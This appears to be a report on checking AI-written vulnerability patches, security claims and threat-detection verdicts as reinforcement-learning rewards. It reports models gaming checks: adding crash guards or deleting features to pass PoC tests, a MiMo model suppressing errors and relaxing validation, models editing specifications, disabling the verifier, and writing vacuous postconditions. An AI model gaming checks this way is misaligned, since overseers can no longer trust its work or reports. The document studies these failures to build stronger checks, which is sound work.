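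Even several automatic checks together can miss a difference that people see. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with the researchers' own agent, Kumushi, on 178 vulnerabilities. Replaying the PoC, running the tests and trying fuzzed variants of the PoC did not show a statistically significant difference between the agents. Both agents produced a plausible patch for 144 of the vulnerabilities, and experts compared these patches without knowing which agent had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and called 37 equal. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The result calls for some caution because the researchers were testing their own system, but the blind comparison reduces the room for bias.

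### What a model would learn from this reward

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at one repair. Three fix the cause, ten add a guard where the program crashes, and three leave the crash in place. A reward based on the PoC gives 1 to the first thirteen and 0 to the other three, so the average is 0.81 and each rewarded attempt scores 0.19 above it. The ten guards receive 77% of the reinforcement. After many such tasks the model should add guards more often, because a guard gets the same reward as a real repair and takes less work. The sanitizer report already shows where the program crashes, while a real repair requires finding where the bad value came from. Deleting the affected feature also gets a reward of 1.

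Le and colleagues also argue that every wrong patch that passes teaches a model to write similar ones, but they did not train a model to test this. Two experiments come closer to testing it, because in both, agents worked towards a check they could see.

When Le and colleagues gave an agent the PoC's source code for 62 bugs in Go projects, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Most of the apparent gain was therefore in passing the check the agent could see.

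In the second experiment described by Wu and colleagues, two models revised their patches after seeing the results of automatically generated tests. The revisions increased the number of patches that passed these tests by 44 in total, but 27 of the additional passes (61%) failed a hidden set of tests, compared with 27% of the patches accepted before the revisions. Revising a patch differs from changing a model's parameters, but both favor whatever passes the visible check.

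Models have still become better at repairing bugs. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, patches from Sonnet 4.0 passed the developers' tests on 44% of all 112 bugs, and patches from Opus 4.7 passed on 61%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which rewards contributed to this improvement. Training with a flawed check can also teach a model something useful, because the model has to understand a good deal of code to stop a crash at all, and some of the rewarded patches are correct.

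Once nearly every attempt passes a check, an agent learns very little from it, because training drops groups in which every attempt passes, as Xiaomi's does. Codex stopped the PoC 97.2% of the time on PatchBench. At that rate, all 16 attempts would succeed in 63% of groups if all tasks were equally easy, and the share is higher still because real tasks differ in difficulty. Four in ten of Codex's patches still fail the fuller validation, but the original PoC can't show which ones. A check that keeps looking for new crashing inputs can catch some of them. In *P2Patch* (2026), an agent that attacked accepted patches got around them in 41% of runs.

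## Stronger checks for patches

Replaying the original PoC takes seconds, but on PatchBench that check accepted about two-thirds of the failed repairs. Designers can add checks that catch more wrong patches. For RL, an added check must be fast and inexpensive enough to run on every attempt, and it should return the same result for the same patch each time. Checks used to audit a few dozen patches can be slower and more expensive.

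### Attacking each accepted patch

The system in *P2Patch* treats each accepted patch as a new target.

1. An attacking agent reads a description of the flaw and builds a PoC, and a program runs it to confirm that it works.
2. A repair agent changes the code until the PoC fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for another way to trigger the same flaw in the repaired program.
4. If a program confirms the new PoC, the patch has to block that one too, and the repair agent tries again. The attacks stop after four rounds.

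A fix in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, contained the kind of error this process can catch. An archive could make the library write files outside the folder it was unpacking into. In 2016 the developers added a check that the destination path began with that folder's path. The check compared characters, so it also accepted a neighboring folder whose name began the same way. The developers fixed this error more than nine years later.

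With Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agents, the attacker got around patches in 41 of 101 runs and found 68 new PoCs. Strengthening a patch did not make the next attack noticeably harder. The attacker succeeded in 41% of 99 first rounds, 37% of 41 second rounds, 53% of 15 third rounds and 50% of 8 fourth rounds. The 41% may somewhat overstate the rate of distinct attacks, because the program confirmed that each new PoC worked but not that it used a different route through the code.

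To judge the final patches, the researchers wrote 390 other PoCs by hand and hid them from both agents. The official fix blocked 324 of them. The table gives the average share that the final patches blocked, with a score of zero where the system produced no acceptable patch.

| PoCs written by hand | One repair attempt | Repair with a PoC to replay | Repair with a PoC and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
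| Blocked by the official fix | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Left open by the official fix | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

The attacks account for most of the improvement, and they never lowered the score on any vulnerability. The patches still let through some PoCs that the official fixes stop. They blocked all of these PoCs for 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities, up from 65 with one repair attempt.

An attacker catches patches that are too narrow, but a patch that disables the whole feature would survive every attack. *P2Patch* relies on regression tests and two human reviewers to catch patches like that. When GPT-5.6-luna played both agents, the reviewers rejected 26 (28%) of the 92 patches that passed every automatic check. With Haiku, they rejected one of 99.

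Attacks are also expensive. The full process cost $2.09 per vulnerability on average, compared with $0.45 for one repair attempt, and a typical run took 26 minutes. For a training step with 1,000 repair attempts, attacking every patch would add about $1,600. The result would also depend on the attacker's skill and on chance, so the same patch might pass one check and fail another.

Trainers could run the attacker less often by saving every confirmed PoC and replaying the collection against later patches for the same flaw. Replaying a saved PoC takes one program run and normally gives the same result each time. The model in training might learn to block only the saved PoCs, so trainers would still have to run the attacker against recent patches from time to time. *P2Patch* uses its PoCs to guide repairs, not to train a model, so this remains a proposal.

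This arrangement bases the defender's reward on the attacker's clear check. A program can confirm in seconds that an attack on a patch succeeded, which proves the patch is wrong. If the attack fails, the trainers learn only that this attacker found nothing within its budget.

A failed attack can also mean that the program didn't build or the test machine broke. *P2Patch* therefore records such cases as "inconclusive" and gives them no credit. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, after the exploit fails on the patched program, removes the patch and confirms that the exploit works again. Both safeguards take little enough computation to use on every attempt.

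### Comparing the patched program with the old one

A good patch should stop the crash and usually leave everything else alone. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, turn this into a check that uses the old, vulnerable program as the reference:

for every input *x* that does not crash the old program, behavior(old, *x*) = behavior(patched, *x*).

The check samples such inputs because nobody can try them all. It needs no correct patch to compare with, unlike PatchBench. It also doesn't require the new code to resemble the developers' fix. Resemblance would be a poor test of correctness, because 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code in a study cited by Wu and colleagues' audit of repair tests (discussed in the previous section).

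One of Sarker and Lahiri's examples comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. A function that looked up a name returned zero when it succeeded. The wrong patch treated zero as a failure, so the program rejected every valid name. The patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but running the old and patched programs on a single valid name exposes the error.

Sarker and Lahiri tested their method on memory-safety flaws from CyberGym. They made 251 wrong patches by changing the developers' fixes slightly, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one, and kept only those that still stopped the crash. Another 134 patches were correct. Running the patched program on harmless inputs and watching for new crashes caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the patched program with the old one caught more, but the number depended on who chose the inputs.

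| How the check works | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Compare on variations of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Compare on inputs that a model writes after reading the code | 46% | 16% |
| Compare on inputs that a model designs to expose this patch | 64% | 18% |
| Compare on the inputs designed for all the patches | 71% | 30% |
| A model reads both versions and runs nothing | 79% | 19% |

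On PatchBench, 45% of the patches that stop the PoC are wrong. At that rate, a check that catches 64% of the wrong patches and rejects 18% of the good ones would leave about 26% of accepted patches wrong. The model that only reads code would leave about 18% wrong. These estimates assume that agents make the same kinds of mistakes that the researchers introduced, which is doubtful.

Agents often add a local guard near a crash. The patched program can then behave exactly like the old one on every harmless input, so comparing the two on those inputs would pass the patch. Attacking the patch is a much better way to find this fault.

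The comparison also wrongly rejects some patches because developers sometimes deliberately change how a program treats harmless inputs, for example to reject malformed data that the old version accepted. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to limitations of their analysis, which suggests that deliberate changes caused most of them. If trainers used the check as a reward, a model could learn to change as little as possible, which favors the local guards that the check can't catch. Sarker and Lahiri recommend that a developer decide whether each difference is intended.

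### Predicting which patches are wrong

Researchers have also built detectors that predict whether a plausible patch is wrong. Some look for suspicious patterns in the code, some run extra tests, and others learn from earlier patches. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, 2026) tested six of these detectors on ordinary Java bugs. To get a realistic mix of correct and incorrect patches, they used every patch that repair tools had produced under the same conditions. Ten older tools had produced 819 patches, of which 129 were correct, and a language model tuned for repair had produced another 170, of which 63 were correct.

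One detector crashed on about half of the older tools' patches, so the researchers compared the other five with a developer who picks patches at random. They counted how many patches the developer would have to read to find a correct one. Random picking did at least as well as the detector on 71% to 96% of the older tools' bugs, depending on the detector.

That result understates how useful the detectors are. The researchers assume that a developer using a detector reads every wrong patch it let through before reaching a correct one. For one bug with 8 correct and 21 wrong patches, a detector passed all 21 wrong ones, so its score was 22 patches read. Without a detector, a developer picking at random from all 29 patches would have a 95% chance of reaching a correct one within 8 tries. A detector that filters out nothing therefore scores worse than having no detector.

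The error rates do not depend on this way of counting, and they are still too high to use the detectors as a reward. The best detector overall, LLM4PatchCorrect, accepted 13% of the older tools' wrong patches but rejected 55% of the correct ones. About 60% of the patches it accepted were wrong, because few of the patches were correct to begin with. Another detector, Invalidator, accepted 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the wrong ones, and took about three minutes per patch. The fastest detector took less than a second.

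A detector that judges how natural code looks passed about half of the older repair tools' wrong patches, but 77% of the language model's. Williams and colleagues suggest that code written by language models looks more natural than the older tools' output. This weakness matters more for training, because such a detector would reward a model for writing natural-looking code, whether or not the code was correct.

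### Grading the patches that pass

Tests and PoCs give every passing patch the same score, even if some are much better than others. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's engineers use language models to rank passing solutions to general coding tasks. They don't do this for the cyber tasks, where they rejected model judges for giving inconsistent verdicts.

For tasks that models usually solve, an agent studies several earlier attempts and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good solution. In training, a grader uses the rubric to score the patch and the way the model worked. The reward is

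test result × solution score × behavior score,

so an attempt that fails the tests still earns zero.

For most other coding tasks, the grader compares all attempts at a task. It ranks the passing attempts by criteria such as how well the approach suits the problem and whether the change affects anything outside the task. Each passing attempt gets a factor between 0 and 1. The training program takes the amount by which the attempt's score exceeds the average, multiplies it by this factor, then rescales the results so that their total stays the same.

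In the earlier example of 16 attempts at one repair, the ten guards receive 77% of the reinforcement. If the grader gives the three real repairs a factor of 1 and the guards a factor of 0.5, the guards' share falls to 63%. If the grader also confuses the two kinds one time in five, which is close to the error rates of the code-reading model in Sarker and Lahiri's test, the guards' share is about 69%. Random mistakes by the grader weaken the correction without reversing it, but a grader that consistently gave guards the higher factor would make the problem worse.

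Even with a perfect grader, every guard in this example still gets some positive reinforcement, because the engineers set a passing attempt's reward to zero only when there is evidence that it relied on a leaked or outside answer. The grader can therefore reduce the effect of a weak test, but success still means passing the test.

When the engineers trained the smaller MiMo model on coding tasks without this grading, it increasingly suppressed errors and relaxed validation to pass tests. With grading, it tended to write smaller and more precise patches. The engineers describe this difference but don't quantify it. Grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million they spent on RL for the larger model, or about $330,000. That is far more than string matching costs, but a large developer can afford it.

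A model can also improve the tests before training starts. Xiaomi's engineers have a coding agent attempt each task four times, and an auditing agent then compares the test results with its own judgment of the patches. A disagreement suggests that a test may be too lax or too strict. The engineers also run the tests eight times to find any that give inconsistent results. They do this work once per task, so the amount doesn't grow with the number of training attempts.

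### Asking the maintainers

Acceptance by a program's maintainers is the closest thing to a real-world judgment of a patch. But the published counts from Anthropic's open-source campaign don't provide an acceptance rate for AI-written patches, because a maintainer may fix a reported problem without using the suggested patch.

Reviewers' decisions in experiments can substitute for maintainers' decisions, but they depend heavily on which model wrote the patches. In *P2Patch*, reviewers rejected between 1% (Haiku) and 28% (GPT-5.6-luna) of each model's patches, although all the patches had passed the same kinds of automatic check. The reviewers worked in pairs that had to resolve their disagreements, and they didn't know which model had written a patch. However, they were not the maintainers and did not have to work with the code afterwards.

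A patch that maintainers have accepted may not fully fix the vulnerability either. *P2Patch* found PoCs that still worked after the official fix for 40 of its 101 vulnerabilities. Because the official fix doesn't stop these PoCs, it can't be used to confirm that they represent real security problems. But developers later closed 14 of the gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

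Maintainers also review patches too slowly for their decisions to serve as a reward, and they have too little time to review many. Williams and colleagues cite a survey finding that only about a fifth of software engineers would review as many as ten patches for one bug. In RL, a group of 16 attempts at a single task could produce more than ten.

### Choosing checks for training and for audits

The costs and weaknesses suggest the following uses.

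| Check | Cost per patch | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the original PoC with and without the patch | Two program runs | Reward |
| Replay saved PoCs from earlier attacks | One program run for each | Reward, if trainers keep adding new ones |
| Launch a new attack | About $1.60 extra, and several minutes | Audit, and a source of new PoCs |
| Compare with the old program | Runs of both versions, plus the cost of choosing inputs | Reward on inputs whose correct result is known, otherwise a warning for a reviewer |
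| Run an overfitting detector | 1 to 326 seconds | Neither, at the measured error rates |
| Rank the passing patches with a model | A model run for each group of attempts | Adjustment to a reward that tests decide |
| Ask an expert | About 45 minutes | Audit |

(The last figure comes from the AI Cyber Challenge study, in which experts took a person-week to review between 50 and 60 patches.)

Of the checks that are easy to run, replaying saved PoCs and comparing behavior on harmless inputs make the best combination. The comparison should catch a patch that removes a feature, which may pass the replay. If a patch adds a guard that misses other routes to the flaw, the comparison may not catch it, but the replay should once an attacker has found one of those routes. Even together, the two checks don't cover inputs that nobody has tried, and only a proof about the code could cover all of them.

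Trainers also need audits to check whether their reward still works, because the model changes as it trains. Suppose an expert spends a week on 50 accepted patches and finds that 10 are wrong. The true share of wrong patches is probably between 11% and 33%, so the audit can reveal a serious problem but not a small weekly change. The ten wrong patches may be more useful than the percentage, because if eight of them share one mistake, the trainers can write a test for it and run it on every later attempt.

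## Judging a claim that code contains no vulnerabilities

Unlike a test of a patch for one known flaw, a claim that a program contains no vulnerabilities covers every input and every kind of flaw. Herley argues that no observation can certify an arbitrary system as secure, and this applies to such a claim. But defenders can estimate how much a search is likely to have missed, and for some programs they can prove that certain failures are impossible.

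### Why testing is not enough

Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken that computer more than 10,000 years. A computer that tests a billion pairs a second could now finish in about seven months, but it would need about 10²² years for two 64-bit numbers, a common size today.

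Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input proves a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and testing them all at a million tests a second takes little more than an hour. Dijkstra's argument was also narrower than his slogan. He held that testers can't establish a program's correctness by looking only at its inputs and outputs, so they have to reason about its structure.

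He also calculated that if each of a program's *N* parts is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability about *p*ᴺ. A program with 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has a 37% chance of being entirely correct.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A program that checks other programs by reading their code doesn't have to run them on every input, but it can't be right about all of them. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a particular property, such as never writing outside its own memory. His proof applies to any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack.

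No checker can correctly determine whether a program misuses memory in every case. Any program can be run inside a simulator that can't misuse memory, with one line added at the end that does so deliberately. The combined program misuses memory exactly when the original program finishes, so a perfect checker would also reveal whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

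The theorem still allows proofs that a particular program is safe. It also allows checkers that sometimes answer "don't know", or that err in only one direction, for example by rejecting every program they can't prove safe.

A checker that accepts code only when it can prove a safety property suits RL fairly well. It never rewards code that lacks the property, but it also doesn't reward safe code that it can't prove safe. A model trained with it should learn to write code that is easy to prove safe, which defenders might welcome.

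### What a failed search shows

Suppose a tester runs *n* random inputs and none of them makes the program fail. If the program fails on a share *p* of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. Halving that bound takes twice as many tests.

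The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that later inputs will come from the same source. An attacker breaks the second assumption by choosing the input. Suppose a program fails only when a four-byte field in its input file has one particular value. A random field has that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million random tests will almost certainly miss the flaw, and the tester's bound will still be true for random inputs. But an attacker who reads the code can put that value in the file.

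A skilled tester or an AI agent that deliberately looks for flaws comes closer to what an attacker does. The rule of three doesn't apply to that kind of search, because the attempts aren't random. How much a failed search lowers the chance of a flaw depends on how often the searcher finds flaws that exist, which testers can measure by planting flaws in copies of the program. Suppose they estimate a 50% chance that the program contains a certain kind of flaw. A failed search reduces that chance to 9% if the agent finds 90% of such flaws, but only to 41% if it finds 30%. Both figures are too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones.

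### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Fuzzing produces a lot of data even when nothing crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to estimate from that data what remains undiscovered. Ecologists who collect insects in a rain forest never catch every species, so they use the rare species they caught to estimate how many they missed. *STADS* treats each input as an insect and its path through the program as its species.

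The estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

f₁ / n,

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f₁* is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. If a fuzzer has run 1,000 inputs and 20 paths have occurred once, the chance is about 2%. To see why, remove any one of the 1,000 inputs and pretend that it comes next. In 20 of the 1,000 cases, none of the other inputs took its path, so it would have been new.

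Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimator. Böhme counts an input that crashes the program as its own species, so the chance of finding a new crash can't be higher than the chance of finding a new species. That gives an upper limit on the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability when none has appeared so far.

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week, and found no crashes.

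| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 78% | 98% |

For crashes alone, the rule of three would put the limit after 24 hours lower, at about 0.02 in a million. The path count is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behavior.

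The estimates for the first day were slightly off. After 24 hours, AFL had found about 5,100 paths, and the 98% figure implies a total of about 5,200, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392. An underestimate is expected because AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so it gets better at finding paths as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, and that an engineer may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level the estimate indicated.

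The estimator can also overstate the risk, for example when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of pieces visited only once jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. On real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of the old one's. Testers who publish a risk figure should therefore name the fuzzer and say what they counted, since both affect the size and direction of the error.

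Even an accurate figure applies only to the next input that this fuzzer would produce from its starting files, and only to flaws that the check recognizes. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) points out that a fuzzer could generate an input that gives an attacker extra privileges without detecting the problem. The paper also describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme set neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable level of risk, so individual researchers relied on experience to decide when to stop.

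Long fuzzing campaigns are too slow for training rewards. In a training step with 1,000 attempts, fuzzing each one for 12 hours would take 12,000 machine-hours.

### Proofs and what they depend on

Formal verification avoids sampling. Someone states precisely what a program must do, and a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that the code does this for every permitted input. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof, so this defensive task has a check as clear as running an exploit.

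seL4 is probably the best-known verified program. It is an operating system kernel, the part of the system that controls what all other programs can do. The value of its proof depends on three things.

- **The specification** is the precise statement of what the kernel must do. Many of its theorems have the form {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. For example, P might be "the caller may write to this block of memory" and Q "no other block has changed".
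- **The proof** shows that the code meets the specification. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), researchers completed a proof for about 10,000 lines of C code in 2009. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that it also rules out crashes and undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array.
- **The trusted base** is everything that the proof doesn't cover but that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice. The 2009 proof covered the C code, so its users had to trust the compiler that turned the code into machine instructions. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, but users still have to trust the processor.

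A kernel can meet its specification and still leak secrets if the specification allows it. Researchers therefore proved separately that the seL4 kernel enforces access rights and controls the flow of information, so that one program's secrets can't affect what another program observes.

Good verification projects list their trusted base, the parts they assume are correct. *Granite* (2026), a paper on a verified processor, lists about 700 lines that define part of the instruction set and what the processor may leak, along with models of the memory and the outside world, the core of the proof checker, and the tool that writes out the finished circuit. The processor design isn't on the list because the proof covers it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) describes a verifier that relies on the Clang compiler. A bug in Clang could undermine its results, and users have to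 make sure that a different compiler or settings don't change what the program does.

### When verified code still fails

In July 2017 a thief took $31 million from users of the blockchain Ethereum. According to Böhme's *STADS*, the thief exploited a flaw in the implementation of a protocol whose cryptography had been formally verified. The proof covered the protocol's design, but nobody had proved that the code was correct.

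A specification can also be wrong. For example, a specification for an access check might require only that it never admit someone without permission, and a check that admits nobody would satisfy that requirement. This resembles the patch that stops a crash by deleting a feature, except that here the check is proven to meet its specification on every input.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that has a model write a specification, code and a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then translates the result into Rust. On two sets of short programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. The specification was probably wrong or incomplete in many of these cases, although a bad test or a translation fault could explain some. On PatchBench, replaying a PoC let through a much larger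 share of wrong patches. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a proof against an imperfect specification may still be a much better reward than a single PoC.

### How well AI writes proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for code with a proof that the code meets it. Nine models tried thousands of tasks in the languages Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust code) and Lean (used mainly for mathematical proofs). On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

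| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's abstract reports the right-hand column, but the middle column is a better guide to what a single model could do. Most solutions took fewer than 100 lines. Models had improved quickly on the easier job of proving existing Dafny code correct, where the best single result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Opus 4.1. This fits Wei's law, since the task is defensive and has a clear check, but it doesn't show that the check caused the improvement.

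Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from a different language. For these tasks, the proofs were valid but did not establish the intended claim. The researchers also had to stop the models from editing the specifications and from using commands that switch the verifier off.

Newer models still do poorly on harder problems. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the strongest prover tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved all the required statements for only 30.49% of programs with human-written specifications. The study also notes that a failed proof doesn't show whether the specification or the prover is at fault, so a reward based on proofs gives no credit for many correct programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software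 Verification* reports that two reasoning models recognized the source of a seL4 theorem, which experts had proved in three steps, but misapplied the specialized proof command it needed.

The models do even worse when they have to produce everything themselves. Vempaty and colleagues report that their system succeeded in 7.79% of 6,870 attempts on one set of Rust problems, compared with a published 5.51% for GPT-5.5. They warn that the two results come from different procedures, so the small lead means little.

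### Specifications that prove nothing

A model that writes both the code and its specification can pass verification by specifying very little. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method, in which the model solves short Python problems by first writing them in Dafny. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when a function finishes. The method's prompt led the model to list expected results instead of postconditions, and Dafny checks those results only when the program runs.

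The paper's headline figure is that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. The researchers acknowledge that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the 5.3% that had any postcondition is the fairer figure. Programs without a postcondition still have some value to a defender, because Dafny proves that they finish and never read outside an array, which is a real but narrow security property.

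A postcondition can be too weak to show that code is correct. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition accepts any result that isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. A program can check in less than 10 milliseconds whether a postcondition refers to the specification, but that check would accept this one. A better check runs the postcondition on answers known to be right or wrong and confirms that it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones.

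In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which covers 110 Dafny programs, the verifier accepted some of Claude Opus 4.5's code even though its postconditions were too weak. One postcondition allowed results it should have excluded. Test cases with known answers exposed the mistakes, and the model could then try again. Weak claims are also common in shorter annotations. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of asserting that the length of a list is at least zero, which is true of every list.

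A specification can also copy a bug from the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications after seeing a description of what a program should do and a faulty implementation of it. The faulty code failed verification against these specifications much more often than it passed. When it passed, the model had more often been misled by the faulty code than simply written too weak a specification. Misled specifications made up 60% of the passing cases for GPT-5.4-mini (38 of 63) and 82% for GPT-5.5. Trainers can reduce this risk by having someone write the specification from the requirements before any code exists, and by not letting the model change it.

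### Claims that a defender can support

A defender can't show that a program contains no vulnerabilities, but can support a claim that names the kind of flaw, the conditions and the amount of searching. These are examples of the form:

- "This function gives the right answer for every 32-bit input, because we tried all 4.3 billion."
- "AFL ran 125 million inputs on this version of the image library, from these starting files, and the sanitizer reported no memory errors."
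- "An agent that finds 90% of the memory errors we plant in this program found none in the original, with a budget of $500."
- "The kernel's C code meets this specification, provided that the compiler and the processor work correctly."

Other people can test each of these claims by repeating the search, extending it, or looking for a false assumption in the trusted base. A program can also produce some of them quickly enough for training. Ten minutes of fuzzing for each of 1,000 attempts takes about 170 machine-hours, which a large developer can run in parallel. However, the reward then covers only the flaws that ten minutes of fuzzing can find.

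A claim based on searching also becomes weaker as the tools improve. For example, OSS Scanner found a serious curl flaw that may already have been in the code in May, when the Mythos Preview scan did not find it. Such claims should therefore include a date and name the model used for the search. A proof doesn't weaken as attackers get better tools, but it has to be redone when the code changes, and it doesn't cover attacks that its formal model leaves out.

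## Checking intrusion detection and threat hunting

Defenders who watch a network have to work out what happened only from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, running programs and network connections. They can't rerun past events to check them again, whereas a tester can rerun a program to look for a flaw that an earlier search missed.

In alert triage, an analyst or AI agent decides whether an attack caused an alert from a detection system, such as one about an unusual login. In threat hunting, the analyst or agent searches the logs for intruders that no alert revealed. Both tasks are easy to score with ground truth, but defenders rarely have it.

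### Why the right answer is hard to get

Analysts can identify a false alarm by investigating it, but a missed attack may go unnoticed. Labels (recorded verdicts on past events) therefore exist mainly for events that somebody already found suspicious, and many of those are unlabeled too. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports from Microsoft's internal measurements that an organization can see up to 232 incidents (groups of related alerts) a day, and that analysts never resolve 51% of them.

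The labels that do exist are analysts' opinions. Saghir's example is a login from an unusual country, which could be a break-in or a business trip. He adds that logs omit many events and that skilled attackers suppress or forge entries, so even a careful analyst can reach the wrong verdict. A reader of Epp's essay objected to his plan for building clear checks because attackers often use valid accounts and ordinary administration tools, so each action is permitted and only the intention is malicious.

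Companies also keep their logs private. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) describes real client data as extremely hard to obtain for research and nearly impossible to publish. *Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) had already listed the lack of training data among the reasons so few real networks used the machine-learning detectors that researchers kept proposing. It also lists the serious consequences of errors and the great variety of normal traffic.

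### Why rare attacks make alarms unreliable

Epp gives an example with a million events a day, 10 of them malicious, so the base rate (the share of events that are malicious) is 1 in 100,000. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is only about 0.1%. The table shows how precision changes with the false-alarm rate if the detector still catches 99% of attacks.

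| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is useless here. An agent that answers "all clear" every time never finds an intruder, yet it gets 99.999% of events right, compared with 99% for the detector in the first row.

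Axelsson (1999) made the original argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that records a million events a day, including two intrusions that leave ten records each. A detector that caught all 20 of those records would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to them. He acknowledged that his figures were assumptions. He also predicted that faster computers would make the problem worse by producing more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

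The arithmetic hasn't changed since, but defenders now rarely apply one detector to every event. Rules that need little compute pick out suspicious events, other software groups them into incidents, and an analyst or agent examines the incidents that rank highest. If the detector in the first row passes its 10,000 alerts to an agent, about one in 1,000 is real, so the agent can tolerate a false-alarm rate a hundred times higher than a detector that judges raw events can. But attacks that the rules miss never reach the agent. Investigation costs are another reason the filter has to be strict. Microsoft's agent costs a median of $2.04 in model fees per investigation, and at that price investigating 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $20,000.

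The low base rate of attacks also causes problems in RL. If trainers reward every correct verdict on a natural stream of events, the agent can earn almost the full reward by always answering "all clear." Trainers can avoid this by making half of the practice events malicious, but then the agent learns too low a threshold for raising an alert. Suppose a sign of attack appears 1,000 times as often in malicious events as in harmless ones. In the practice set, an event with that sign is malicious 99.9% of the time. On the real network, where attacks are 1 in 100,000 events, such an event is malicious about 1% of the time.

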